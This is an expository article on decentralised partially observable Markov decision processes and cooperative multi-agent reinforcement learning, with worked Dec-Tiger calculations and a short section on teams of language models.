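# The Dec-POMDP Model of Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks and Its Use in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

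## Background: from one decision-maker to a team that cannot share what it sees

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is a mathematical model of a team whose members all receive the same reward while each acts only on its own observations. Researchers use it to model groups of robots, sensor networks, routers passing packets and traffic lights along connected roads. Constant communication is impossible or impractical in these systems, so each member must act on partial information even though the outcome depends on the whole team's actions. The model is also the usual starting point for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which such teams learn by trial and error. It extends two older models of a single decision-maker, and much of its difficulty arises because tools designed for one agent stop working when a second is added.

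### One agent that sees the state

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes one agent acting over a sequence of time steps. For example, the agent might be a robot that clears rubbish from an office and always knows its position, its battery level and how full every bin is. These facts make up the state, s. At each step the robot picks an action a, such as moving, lifting a bin or recharging, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). Wheels slip and people throw things away, so the result is uncertain even though the robot knows the current state. A reward R(s, a) scores each step, and is positive when the robot empties a bin and negative when its battery runs flat. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

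A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, the total can be a plain sum. If the task never ends, a plain sum may grow without limit, so a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Under a fixed horizon, a good policy also depends on the time left, since a robot with two steps left should not set out for a bin ten steps away. In both cases, the policy does not depend on how the robot reached its current state.

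### When the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all of this, except that the agent can no longer see the state. After action a leads to state s′, the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | a, s′). The observation may be wrong, and different states may produce the same one, so the latest observation alone is a poor guide to the state and the past becomes useful again.

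The agent can use its past by keeping a belief: a probability for each state, given everything it has done and observed. After each action and observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = [ Σ_s b(s) · Pr(s′, o | s, a) ] / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in and weights each by how probable it was. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

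Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that a bin is full, each look at the bin is right with probability 0.8, and nobody touches the bin between looks. One "full" result raises the belief to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. One "full" and one "empty", in either order, bring the belief back to 0.5, so the robot doesn't need to remember which came first.

In general, an agent can forget its history without losing anything useful, as long as it keeps its belief. The past affects future rewards and observations only through the current state, and the belief already gives the probability of each possible current state. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same probabilities of future rewards and observations, whatever the agent does next, so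 a planner can treat the POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs.

An agent that acts on its belief can also calculate how much information is worth. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) contrasts acting on the belief with classical control, which typically estimates the state first and then acts as if the estimate were certain. Suppose the reward is 10 for hauling away a full bin, −20 for hauling away an empty one, and −1 for looking. If the bin is equally likely to be full or empty, hauling it away immediately is worth −5 on average and leaving it is worth 0. Looking first and hauling only after a reading of "full", which is correct 80% of the time, is worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20) − 1 = 1. A controller that treats its best guess as fact would never look, because it would expect to gain nothing from the reading.

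### Learning values without a model

Unlike a planner, a reinforcement learner does not know the probabilities T and O, so it has to find good behaviour by acting and recording what happens. The value-based methods in later sections all descend from Q-learning, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) explains first for a single agent. The action-value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent with correct values needs no further planning, because it can take the action with the highest Q in each state.

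Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each state and action. After taking a in s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best value available at the next state. The learning rate α is the fraction of this error added to the old estimate. If the old entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best next value is 10 and γ = 0.9, then the newer estimate is 10 and the error is 6. With α = 0.1, the entry moves to 4.6. For a single agent that sees the state, the table converges to the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

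When the state is hidden, reinforcement learning mostly replaces s in the table with the history h, the agent's own sequence of past actions and observations. It seldom uses the belief instead, because the Bayes update requires T and O, which the learner lacks. The table's update rule keeps its form, with h for s and the lengthened history h′ for s′. But the table becomes too large to manage. A robot with three actions and two possible observations has 6¹⁰ possible histories after ten steps, about 60 million.

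A neural network can replace the table. It takes the state as input and outputs an estimated value for every action, even in states not seen in training. When the state is hidden, recurrent layers can provide a memory in place of the full history. This memory is a list of numbers that the network updates at each new observation, using the previous numbers and the observation.

The deep Q-network, the best-known version without recurrence, learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the squared temporal-difference error. To keep learning stable, training uses single steps drawn at random from a store of past experience and computes the newer estimate with an older copy of the network. A recurrent network cannot learn from isolated steps, because its memory at step 20 depends on the 19 steps before. Amato notes that training should, strictly speaking, replay whole episodes in order, but that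 many implementations cut them to a fixed length, such as ten steps. If the robot last checked a bin fifty steps ago, that check then falls outside the training sequence. A learned memory also lacks the guarantee that comes with a belief, so it may discard a detail that later turns out to matter.

### Two robots, one reward

In Oliehoek and Amato's example, the office has two robots. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes two, and the large bins fill faster because more people use them. Each robot knows its own battery level and senses bins and the other robot only at close range. Constant radio contact would overload the office network and waste energy, so for long stretches neither robot knows where the other is or what it has found. They share one reward, which is large for emptying a full large bin together, small for emptying a small bin, and negative for a flat battery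 or an overflowing bin. Because the reward is shared, neither robot has any reason to mislead the other, and the remaining difficulty is their limited information.

With two robots, neither can compute the belief update, because it requires the joint action and the joint observation, and each robot knows only its own part of these. Suppose the first robot passed a full bin an hour ago. Whether the bin is still full depends on whether the second robot has been there since, and the first robot can estimate the probability of that only by assuming something about the second robot's policy.

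Even correct probabilities over states would not be enough. Suppose that exactly one of two large bins is full, with even odds of left or right, and that each robot gets an independent reading of which bin is full, correct with probability 0.8. The team scores a point only if both robots go to the full bin. A robot that reads "left" correctly assigns probability 0.8 to the left bin being full. Yet if each robot follows its own reading, going left succeeds with probability 0.64, because the partner's reading must also be correct. No other pair of rules does better. If both robots ignore their readings and always go left, they succeed with probability 0.5, and if only one does so, they succeed with probability 0.4. If the robots could pool their readings, they would succeed with probability 0.8 by following the readings when they agree and going to a prearranged bin when they conflict.

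Pooling the two readings raises 0.64 to 0.8, but the state is still hidden because both readings can be wrong. The team becomes a single agent that controls both robots and faces a POMDP. Without pooling, each robot has to predict what its partner will do, which depends on a history it has not seen.

In a Dec-POMDP, a policy generally maps an agent's entire individual history to its action. A lone agent can replace its history with a belief, but Oliehoek and Amato report that no known statistic compresses a team member's history in this way without losing reward. A planner can merge some histories that meet a special criterion, but the policy must still be defined over the histories that remain. Researchers have also defined multi-agent beliefs, which cover the other agents' future policies as well as the state. A planner can use these to work out how one agent should respond if the others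 behave in a given way, but a robot cannot use them to choose its actions until the others' policies have been settled.

### Where the model came from

Economists were studying such teams by the 1950s. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) sought a scientific account of organisations, starting with the team as "a particularly simple form of organization". He drew on the theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory and the theory of communication. In 1962 Roy Radner proved a result about static teams that Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, treat as seminal. In a static team, no member's action affects what another member observes. If the team's cost is smooth and strictly convex in the actions, then under Radner's conditions a set of policies that no single member can improve alone is also the best for the team. When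 the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, linear policies are optimal.

Convexity is very important there, as shown by a small example from *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026). Two agents each choose between a and b, and both receive the reward in the table.

| | Second agent plays a | Second agent plays b |
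|---|---|---|
| First agent plays a | 2 | −10 |
| First agent plays b | −10 | 6 |

If both agents start out playing a nine times in ten, the first can expect 0.8 from a and −8.4 from b, so it switches to always playing a. The second then does the same. Neither can now gain by switching alone, so the team keeps getting 2 when it could get 6. Improving one policy at a time leaves the team with a suboptimal joint policy in this game, even though the agents share a reward and nothing is hidden from them.

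The problem is harder when one member's action changes what another observes. Hans Witsenhausen, who worked on decentralised stochastic control, devised a problem with two decision-makers, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, in which the second sees only a noisy version of the first one's action. He proved that an optimal solution exists and that it is not linear, although the problem's form suggests it would be. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2015 that its explicit form was still unknown. The first agent's action both moves the system and sends a signal, and the best compromise between the two need not be simple. Sinha and colleagues place Dec-POMDPs in the same family of problems. Standard dynamic programming, which solves single-agent problems by working backwards from the last step, assumes one decision-maker who forgets nothing, which a team does not have.

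*Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2005) credits Karl Åström with introducing the single-agent POMDP in the 1960s. Artificial intelligence researchers took it up in the 1990s. In 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman extended it to several agents in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* and named the result the DEC-POMDP. Their motivating example was two robots pushing a box, which lose pushing time whenever they communicate. They acknowledged that control theorists already had similar models and that Leonid Peshkin and colleagues were using essentially the same one under another name. Their own contribution was a proof that solving a DEC-POMDP exactly is far harder than solving a POMDP.

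Pynadath and Tambe, in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002), came to nearly the same model from a different problem. Existing theories of teamwork prescribed when agents should commit to a goal or inform their partners, but offered no way to measure how far this advice fell short of the best possible behaviour. Their multiagent team decision problem explicitly represents each agent's internal belief state, and a further version adds messages that carry a penalty. As long as agents remember everything they observe, the belief state holds only the list of past observations, and Seuken and Zilberstein conclude that the two models are equivalent, though Dec-POMDP became the usual name.

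Most papers on cooperative multi-agent learning now start with the Dec-POMDP model. Amato, for example, states the learning problem as a Dec-POMDP before presenting any algorithm for teams. Learning researchers have kept the definition used in planning but mostly dropped the assumption that the transition and observation probabilities are known. Nearly all of their methods estimate values from sampled experience without building a model of the environment.

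## Writing a team task down as a Dec-POMDP

To write a task as a Dec-POMDP, a modeller specifies each element of the tuple ⟨I, S, {A_i}, T, {Ω_i}, O, R, H, γ, b₀⟩. The table lists these elements for the office with two robots. Amato includes both a horizon H and a discount factor γ in the definition, although most tasks need only one of them.

| Part | What it is | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| I | The agents, numbered 1 to n | The two robots |
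| S | The states | Robot positions, battery levels, how full each bin is |
| A_i | Agent i's actions | Move, lift a bin, recharge |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | Wheel slip, battery drain, people throwing things away |
| Ω_i | Agent i's possible observations | Its own battery level, and any bins or robot within range |
| O | Probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the next state | Sensor errors |
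| R | The team's reward for a joint action in a state | Positive for emptied bins, negative for a flat battery or an overflowing bin |
| H or γ | Horizon or discount factor | One working day |
| b₀ | Probability of each starting state | Both robots charged, all bins empty |

At each step, the agents choose actions at the same time. Their choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, a_n), and the environment moves from state s to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). A joint observation o = (o₁, …, o_n) then occurs with probability O(o | a, s′), and agent i receives only its own part, o_i.

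### Choices behind the parts

The state has to include everything that affects what happens next, even facts no agent can sense. If the bins fill faster on Fridays, the day of the week belongs in the state. Some tasks need few states. Oliehoek and Amato describe two network nodes that share a channel and lose their messages if both send at once. The state records only whether each node has a message waiting, which gives four states.

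In the standard definition, an agent has the same actions in every state. A robot can therefore choose "lift" when no bin is nearby, and the modeller has to decide what happens then. For example, the action could waste a step.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and an eleventh agent would raise this to almost 49 million. A full table for T needs one number for every combination of state, joint action and next state, so with 100 states it would have nearly 100 billion entries. The number of joint observations grows in the same way. Modellers can often avoid such tables by using the structure of the task. In a sensor network, for example, each reading may depend only on the sensor's own surroundings, so a small observation function for each sensor can replace the joint one. Reinforcement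 learning researchers usually write a simulator instead, which only has to produce one next state at a time.

O is defined over joint observations because the agents' errors may be related, as when fog blurs two cameras at once. If the errors are independent, the modeller can multiply the agents' separate observation probabilities to get O.

The reward can determine whether the agents should use their observations. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with two rescuers and a victim behind one of two doors. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8. The team scores 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the other, and it receives a penalty if they split up. With a penalty of 2, the best policy is to follow the signals, which earns 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 2 = 5.36 on average. With a penalty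 of 20, following the signals earns −0.4 on average, so it is better to ignore them and always enter the same door together, which earns 0. A trained team that ignores its observations may therefore have learned the best policy.

### What the agents do not know

An agent in a Dec-POMDP does not see its teammates' actions by default. If a robot can watch its partner lift a bin, the modeller has to include the lift in the robot's observations.

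Agents do not see the reward either. Oliehoek and Amato point out that a reward could reveal something about the state that the observations do not. If the agents will know their rewards when they act, the modeller should include them in the observations. A learning algorithm needs the rewards, but it can use them to adjust the policies during training, and the agents then act without them.

The tuple also has no separate channel for messages, so agents can communicate only if one agent's action affects what another observes. In Oliehoek and Amato's example, one agent can mark a blackboard and the other can see the mark, whose meaning depends entirely on the agents' policies. If sending a message is a separate action, a robot can't also move in that step. A modeller can allow both by defining each action as a move plus a message, but then five moves and four messages give each robot 20 actions.

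Agents can also share information without sending messages. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) describes robots that choose a meeting place according to where one of them sees the other. Robots can also coordinate through something neither controls, such as the weather, by agreeing to meet in one place if the sun shines and in another if it doesn't. The model restricts what agents share while acting, but they can settle their joint policy, including agreements like these, beforehand.

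### Dec-Tiger in full

Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced Dec-Tiger in 2003, and it is small enough to write out completely. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure, with even odds at the start, so the two states are "tiger left" and "tiger right". At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. The team receives these rewards:

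| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| One listens, the other opens left | −101 | 9 |
| One listens, the other opens right | 9 | −101 |
| Both open left | −50 | 20 |
| Both open right | 20 | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |

Each agent that listens reduces the team's reward by 1. Opening the tiger's door reduces it by 100 if one agent does so alone, but by only 50 if both do so together. The agents therefore have good reason to open the same door at the same time, even when they aren't sure which door is safe.

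If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Both hear correctly with probability 0.7225, both hear wrongly with probability 0.0225, and they hear different things with probability 0.255. If either agent opens a door, the problem resets. The tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door, and each agent hears "left" or "right" with equal probability, regardless of where the tiger is. The task continues until the horizon, so the team can collect the treasure several times.

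Neither agent observes that a reset has happened. Suppose one agent has heard the tiger on the left three times when its partner opens a door. The first agent still hears "left" or "right" as usual, so it cannot tell that its earlier observations are now useless. It could tell if it saw the reward, because the team receives −2 when both agents listen and either 9 or −101 when one listens and the other opens a door.

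Each agent also has to guess what its partner has heard. After hearing "left" once, an agent can assign probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, but only 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 to its partner also having heard "left".

### Checking that the model fits

A Dec-POMDP requires one reward for the whole team. If agents have different rewards, as robots owned by competing companies might, the task is a partially observable stochastic game. These games generally have no single best joint policy, because a change that helps one agent may hurt another. Analysts instead look for equilibria, which are joint policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Garrido-Merchán notes that a Dec-POMDP is the same game with equal rewards, and that every optimal joint policy is then an equilibrium. However, an equilibrium may not be optimal, as in the earlier payoff table, where neither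 agent could improve on a reward of 2 by changing its policy alone, although together they could have had 6.

The model also assumes that agents cannot share all their observations without delay, error or penalty. If they could, the team would act as a single agent, and the task would be a multi-agent POMDP. Its solution would be a pooled-information policy, which chooses the joint action based on all the agents' observations.

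The tuple is identical in the two cases. Oliehoek and Amato acknowledge that the traditional definition of a Dec-POMDP is incomplete because it does not specify what the agents can communicate. They propose defining the environment separately from the information each agent can use. A modeller should therefore fill in the tuple and also state what each agent's policy takes as input.

If the joint observation always determines the state, the task is a decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two robots trying to meet on a grid. The state consists of their two positions, and each robot knows only its own, so together they know the state. If the state also includes rough terrain that neither robot can sense, the task is no longer a Dec-MDP. Dec-Tiger isn't one either, because when both agents hear "left", the tiger is on the left with probability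 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or only about 0.97. A Dec-MDP is still as hard to solve in the worst case as a Dec-POMDP.

Some Dec-MDPs are easier to solve because the agents hardly affect each other. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that if neither robot's actions influence the other's movements or observations, each robot can act optimally based on its current position and the time, without remembering its history. The robots still share a reward, so they must plan together. The result does not apply if they can push the same obstacle, or if one robot's flashlight changes what the other sees.

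At one extreme, every agent sees the full state, so the team can solve a single MDP, and each agent can work out the best joint action and carry out its own part. If several joint actions are equally good, the agents need to agree in advance on which to choose. At the other extreme, observations contain no information about the state, so the best each agent can do is follow a fixed sequence of actions. In Dec-Tiger with 50% hearing accuracy, the agents would do best to listen at every step, because listening gives the team a reward of −2 per step, while opening the same door together would give −15 on average.

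### When agents can share some of the time

Many real teams can share information only some of the time. Ships and aircraft may lose contact when someone jams their signals, and robots may have a connection in only one part of a building. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) proposes a model for such teams, the semi-decentralised POMDP.

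Their model adds a probability distribution over how long each agent must wait before it can next share information. The wait can depend on the state and on the agents' actions, so a robot may take a detour to reach a place where it can talk to its partner. In most earlier models of limited communication, the agents' actions do not affect whether they can communicate later. Agents in contact pool their histories on a common "blackboard" and use it to choose their actions together, while an agent out of contact records only its own actions and observations and acts on those.

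Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their model includes the Dec-POMDP and the multi-agent POMDP as special cases, along with models in which messages arrive late or carry a penalty. A modeller could also express intermittent sharing in an ordinary Dec-POMDP by adding the waiting times to the state and the shared histories to the observations. The separate model is more convenient because the Dec-POMDP's set of observations would have to include every history an agent might receive.

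The table compares the best possible expected total rewards in four of their test problems.

| Problem | Horizon | No sharing | Some sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 8 | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |
| Fire-fighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box-pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the paper's version of Dec-Tiger, two agents that both listen have a 75% chance of sharing their histories, which more than doubles the best reward the team can earn. The paper gives the hearing accuracy as 75% too, but the values in its table are too high for that accuracy. A team that pooled its readings could then earn at most 44 in eight steps, even if every pair of readings agreed. The values fit the standard accuracy of 85%.

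Sharing matters much less in some of the other problems. The two firefighters can share only when they tackle the same house, which gains them nothing, and even full sharing would raise their reward by only 0.09. In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a ship must work together to pick up a patient and deliver them to a hospital. They can share only in certain positions near the pickup and delivery points, but this recovers about 96% of the value of full sharing. A designer could use such comparisons to decide whether to buy a better radio.

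### How learning papers change the definition

Learning papers often use a slightly different tuple, though some of the changes are harmless. For example, Goldman and Zilberstein let the reward also depend on the next state, but a planner can recover R(s, a) by averaging over the possible next states.

Other papers, such as *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), make each agent's observation a fixed function of the state. In principle this loses nothing, because the modeller can move the noise into the state. Dec-Tiger would then have eight states, one for each combination of the tiger's position and the two agents' latest readings. But if the modeller leaves the noise out, an agent that looks twice at an unchanged state sees the same thing both times and learns nothing from the second look. Agents can still lack information because their view is limited, but they no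 longer have to judge how reliable their sensors are.

Amato warns that some papers use the word "state" for the joint observation or the joint history. Treating the joint observation as the true state assumes a Dec-MDP, because it leaves out any fact that no agent can see. In Dec-Tiger, the joint observation "left, left" would count as the same state whether the agents had heard it once or five times in a row. A value learned for that state would average over situations in which the team should have different levels of confidence about opening a door.

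Some papers also make each agent's policy depend only on its latest observation. This greatly reduces the number of policies to search, but Amato notes that the team can then do arbitrarily worse than one whose agents use their histories. In Dec-Tiger, such agents could not compare what they heard each time they listened. A milder simplification keeps all past observations but drops the agent's own past actions. This loses no information if the policy is deterministic, because the agent can work out its past actions from its observations. An agent that sometimes chooses at random can't always do so.

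### Teams of language models

Researchers have also started to describe teams of language models as Dec-POMDPs. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls this the typical way to formalise the joint training of such teams.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) divides the state into a part that the computer system can access, such as file contents, and a part known only to the user. Each agent's observation is the prompt it receives, and its action is its entire response, including any messages or tool calls. The horizon is the maximum number of turns. An agent's history must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text that a language model can process at once, so in a long task the agent may lose the beginning of its history.

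Papers differ in how they model messages. In *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team* (2025), an agent's action is either a physical act, such as grabbing an object, or a message to the other agents, so sending a message takes the place of a physical act. In Chen and colleagues' model, a single response can contain both a message and a tool call.

If each action is a response of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible actions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* that value-based methods are typically ineffective for this reason. Both papers instead train the policies directly, by making better responses more probable.

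In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, two agents reorganise a file system. One can only read files, and the other can only change them. The first agent has to find the relevant file paths and report them at least one turn before the second can move, copy or delete anything. A standard method for training the pair succeeded on 58.9% of tasks, compared with 66.9% for a single trained agent that could both read and write. Chen and colleagues' method raised the pair's success rate to 73.0%. It gives each agent a learned memory, which training encourages to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action.

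The test set had only 13 tasks, and the standard deviation was 8 points for both the single agent and the standard pair, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Still, the experimenters chose to split reading from writing. If nothing prevents one agent from doing both jobs, a modeller should first check whether the task needs a team.

Liu and colleagues use one tuple for two kinds of team. The task is a Dec-POMDP if each agent responds to its own history, and a multi-agent POMDP if agents respond to the joint history. Both kinds of team learn from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, with a person or an AI system picking the better of two attempts at a task. The researchers also compared attempts by agents that saw only their own histories with attempts by a team that pooled its information, and trained the separate agents on those comparisons. This worked poorly in most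 of the tasks, which included writing, coding and travel planning. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the difference in information, since the pooled team could respond to things that the separate agents could not know.

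## Computing what a joint policy is worth

The value of a joint policy is the total reward the team can expect if every agent follows its part of the policy from the start. A planner who knows T, O and R can calculate this value exactly for a finite horizon without running the team.

### Histories and policy trees

In Dec-Tiger, an agent's history might be "listened, heard left, listened, heard right". The joint history lists every agent's history, and no agent sees it while acting. With three actions and two observations, each agent has six possible histories after one step and 36 after two.

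Under a deterministic policy, an agent can reach only four of these 36, one for each possible sequence of two sounds. A policy can therefore be a tree that starts with one action and branches on each observation that might follow. For three steps of Dec-Tiger, the tree contains one action for the first step, two for the second and four for the third.

The calculations below use this tree for both agents:

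- Listen at steps 1 and 2, whatever the first sound was.
- At step 3, open the right door after "left, left" and the left door after "right, right".
- If the two sounds disagreed, listen again.

A joint policy has one tree per agent, and the trees may differ. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) gives an example with two firefighters and a row of three burning houses. In the best three-step plan, one firefighter starts at the middle house, which helps stop the fire spreading to its neighbours. The other starts at an end house, stays if it sees flames, and otherwise goes to the opposite end.

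Together, the trees determine a joint action for every joint history, but they cannot produce every mapping from joint histories to joint actions, because an agent that has heard "left, left" must take the same action whatever its partner has heard.

### The recursion

To value a joint policy π, the planner works with pairs (s, h), where s is the state and h is the joint history. The state and the joint action determine the reward and the chances of what happens next, and the joint history determines the joint action, π(h). The value of a pair is the immediate reward plus the average value of the pairs that may follow:

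V(s, h) = R(s, π(h)) + Σ_s′ Σ_o T(s′ | s, π(h)) · O(o | π(h), s′) · V(s′, h′)

Here h′ is the joint history h extended with the joint action and the joint observation o. No steps follow the last one, so V(s, h) there is R(s, π(h)). The planner starts at the last step and works back to the first, where the history is empty, then averages the values of the starting states, weighted by b₀.

The last step of three-step Dec-Tiger has two states and 16 joint observation histories, which make 32 pairs. With ten agents instead of two, there would be about two million pairs. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, reduce this computation for teams that contain groups of interchangeable agents. If 8 of 12 identical agents do one thing and 4 do another, all 495 ways to assign the roles have the same result, so it is enough to count how many agents follow each tree.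 With a fixed number of groups, the computation needed to value a joint policy then grows polynomially with the number of agents instead of exponentially.

If the model is unknown or too large, the usual alternative is to simulate episodes and average their total rewards. An accurate estimate can take many episodes. In three-step Dec-Tiger, the total reward under the policy above has a standard deviation of about 24, so an average over 100 episodes would have a standard error of about 2.4, nearly half the true value of 5.19.

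### Dec-Tiger over three steps

Suppose the tiger is on the left. By symmetry, the result is the same if it is on the right. Both agents listen twice, which gives the team −2 each time, −4 in total, and leaves the tiger where it is. Each agent has then heard "left, left" with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, "right, right" with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. The agents' errors are independent, so multiplying one agent's probability by the other's gives the chance of each joint outcome at step 3.

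| What the agents do at step 3 | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open right | 0.5220 | 20 | 10.440 |
| One opens right, the other listens | 0.3685 | 9 | 3.316 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.130 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.251 |
| One opens left, the other listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.159 |
| Both open left | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.025 |
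| Total | 1 | | 9.191 |

The last step is worth about 9.19 and the whole policy about 5.19, which is the highest value two agents can achieve in three steps without sharing observations.

The recursion gives the same total using the values at step 2. When the tiger is on the left, the remaining two steps are worth 14.70 if both agents have heard "left" once, −10.78 if they have heard different sounds, and −30.33 if both have heard "right". Weighting these values by their probabilities of 0.7225, 0.255 and 0.0225 gives 7.19, and adding the −2 for listening at step 1 gives 5.19.

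A fourth step makes the team slightly worse off. Oliehoek and colleagues report a best value of 4.80 for four steps, which the agents get by listening three times and opening a door only if all three sounds agree. The third sound raises the value of the last step by 1.61, but listening for it reduces the total by 2, and the agents have no way to wait without a penalty.

The best value also depends on the starting probabilities. If the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.8, the best four-step value is 11.19. The agents can get this by both opening the right-hand door immediately, which is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6 on average, and using the three-step policy after the reset.

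### Why deterministic policies are enough

An agent could also choose its actions at random, but over a finite horizon this cannot raise the best value. An agent that tosses a coin for each random choice could instead make all the tosses it might need before the task begins and record the results. It would then be following a deterministic tree picked at random. If every agent did this, the team's expected reward would be an average of the values of deterministic joint policies, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

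With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many deterministic joint policies, so one of them must be the best. Oliehoek and colleagues prove this using a 1953 theorem by Harold Kuhn to replace step-by-step randomness with a random choice of tree. In principle, a planner could find the optimum by evaluating every deterministic joint policy, but the number of policies grows extremely fast with the horizon.

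### What sharing would be worth

The best pooled-information policy is worth at least as much as the best decentralised one, because a team that pools its observations can ignore the extra information and follow the decentralised policy's trees.

In three-step Dec-Tiger, a team that pools its observations has heard four sounds by the last step. Its best policy is for both agents to listen twice, then open the door opposite the side that most of the sounds came from, or listen again if there is a tie. The agents open the treasure's door with probability 0.8905, open the tiger's with probability 0.0120, and face a tie with probability 0.0975. The last step is therefore worth 0.8905 × 20 − 0.0120 × 50 − 0.0975 × 2, or about 17.02. The first two steps are worth −2 each, so the whole policy is worth about 13.02.

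The difference from 5.19, about 7.82, is the price of not sharing observations. It has three parts:

- When one agent is sure of the correct door and the other is undecided, a separate team gets 9 and a pooled team gets 20. This accounts for 4.05.
- When the agents are sure of different doors, a separate team gets −100, while a pooled team recognises the tie and gets −2. This accounts for 3.19.
- When one agent is wrongly sure and the other is undecided, a separate team gets −101 and a pooled team −50. This accounts for the remaining 0.59.

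With only two steps, the agents lose more by not sharing what they hear. If each agent listens once and then opens the door opposite its own sound, they choose different doors 25.5% of the time, and the last step is worth −12.18 on average. The best they can do is listen twice, for a total of −4. A team that pools its sounds can listen once, then open a door if the two sounds agree and listen again if they don't, for a total of about 10.8. The gap is 14.8, almost twice as large as over three steps, where each agent can check a second sound against its first and so partly make up for the lack of sharing.

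Oliehoek and colleagues also prove that shortening the delay before agents receive each other's observations never lowers the best value. The table shows this for Dec-Tiger.

| What each agent knows when it acts | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Its own observations | −4 | 5.19 |
| Its own observations, and its partner's one step late | −4 | 8.82 |
| Both agents' observations | 10.82 | 13.02 |
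| Where the tiger is | 40 | 60 |

Delayed sharing is useless over two steps because the partner's only relevant sound arrives after the last action. Over three steps, the agents know both of the first two sounds before they choose a door, so they can open the same one if the sounds agree.

These higher values are upper bounds on what a decentralised team can achieve, and they may be far above it. Over three steps, the best decentralised policy earns 5.19, which is only 40% of the pooled value.

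### What one agent can believe

In Dec-Tiger, an agent that has heard "left, left" and knows that its partner listened both times can assign probability 0.97 to the tiger being on the left. But the agent can't determine its best action from this probability alone.

The agent's best action can change with the partner's policy even if the agent's probabilities for the tiger's location stay the same. If the partner follows the tree described above, opening the right door at the last step is worth 11.06 on average, and listening is worth 3.72. If the partner is instead going to open the left door regardless of what it has heard, opening the right door gives −100, and listening gives −97.7 on average. The agent's best action is then to open the left door as well, for an average of −47.9, even though it is almost certain that the tiger is there.

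A multiagent belief therefore assigns a probability to each pair (s, q), where s is the state and q lists the trees the other agents will follow from now on. At the last step, each tree is a single action, so the belief of an agent that has heard "left, left" is small enough to show in full.

| | Partner opens right | Partner listens | Partner opens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.7007 | 0.2473 | 0.0218 |
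| Tiger right | 0.0007 | 0.0077 | 0.0218 |

Multiplying each probability by the team's reward for opening right and adding the results gives the 11.06 above. With more steps left, the agent would compare whole trees in the same way. Oliehoek and Amato show that it can also update the belief by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. The update must account for every observation the partner might have made, since each would lead to a different branch of the partner's tree.

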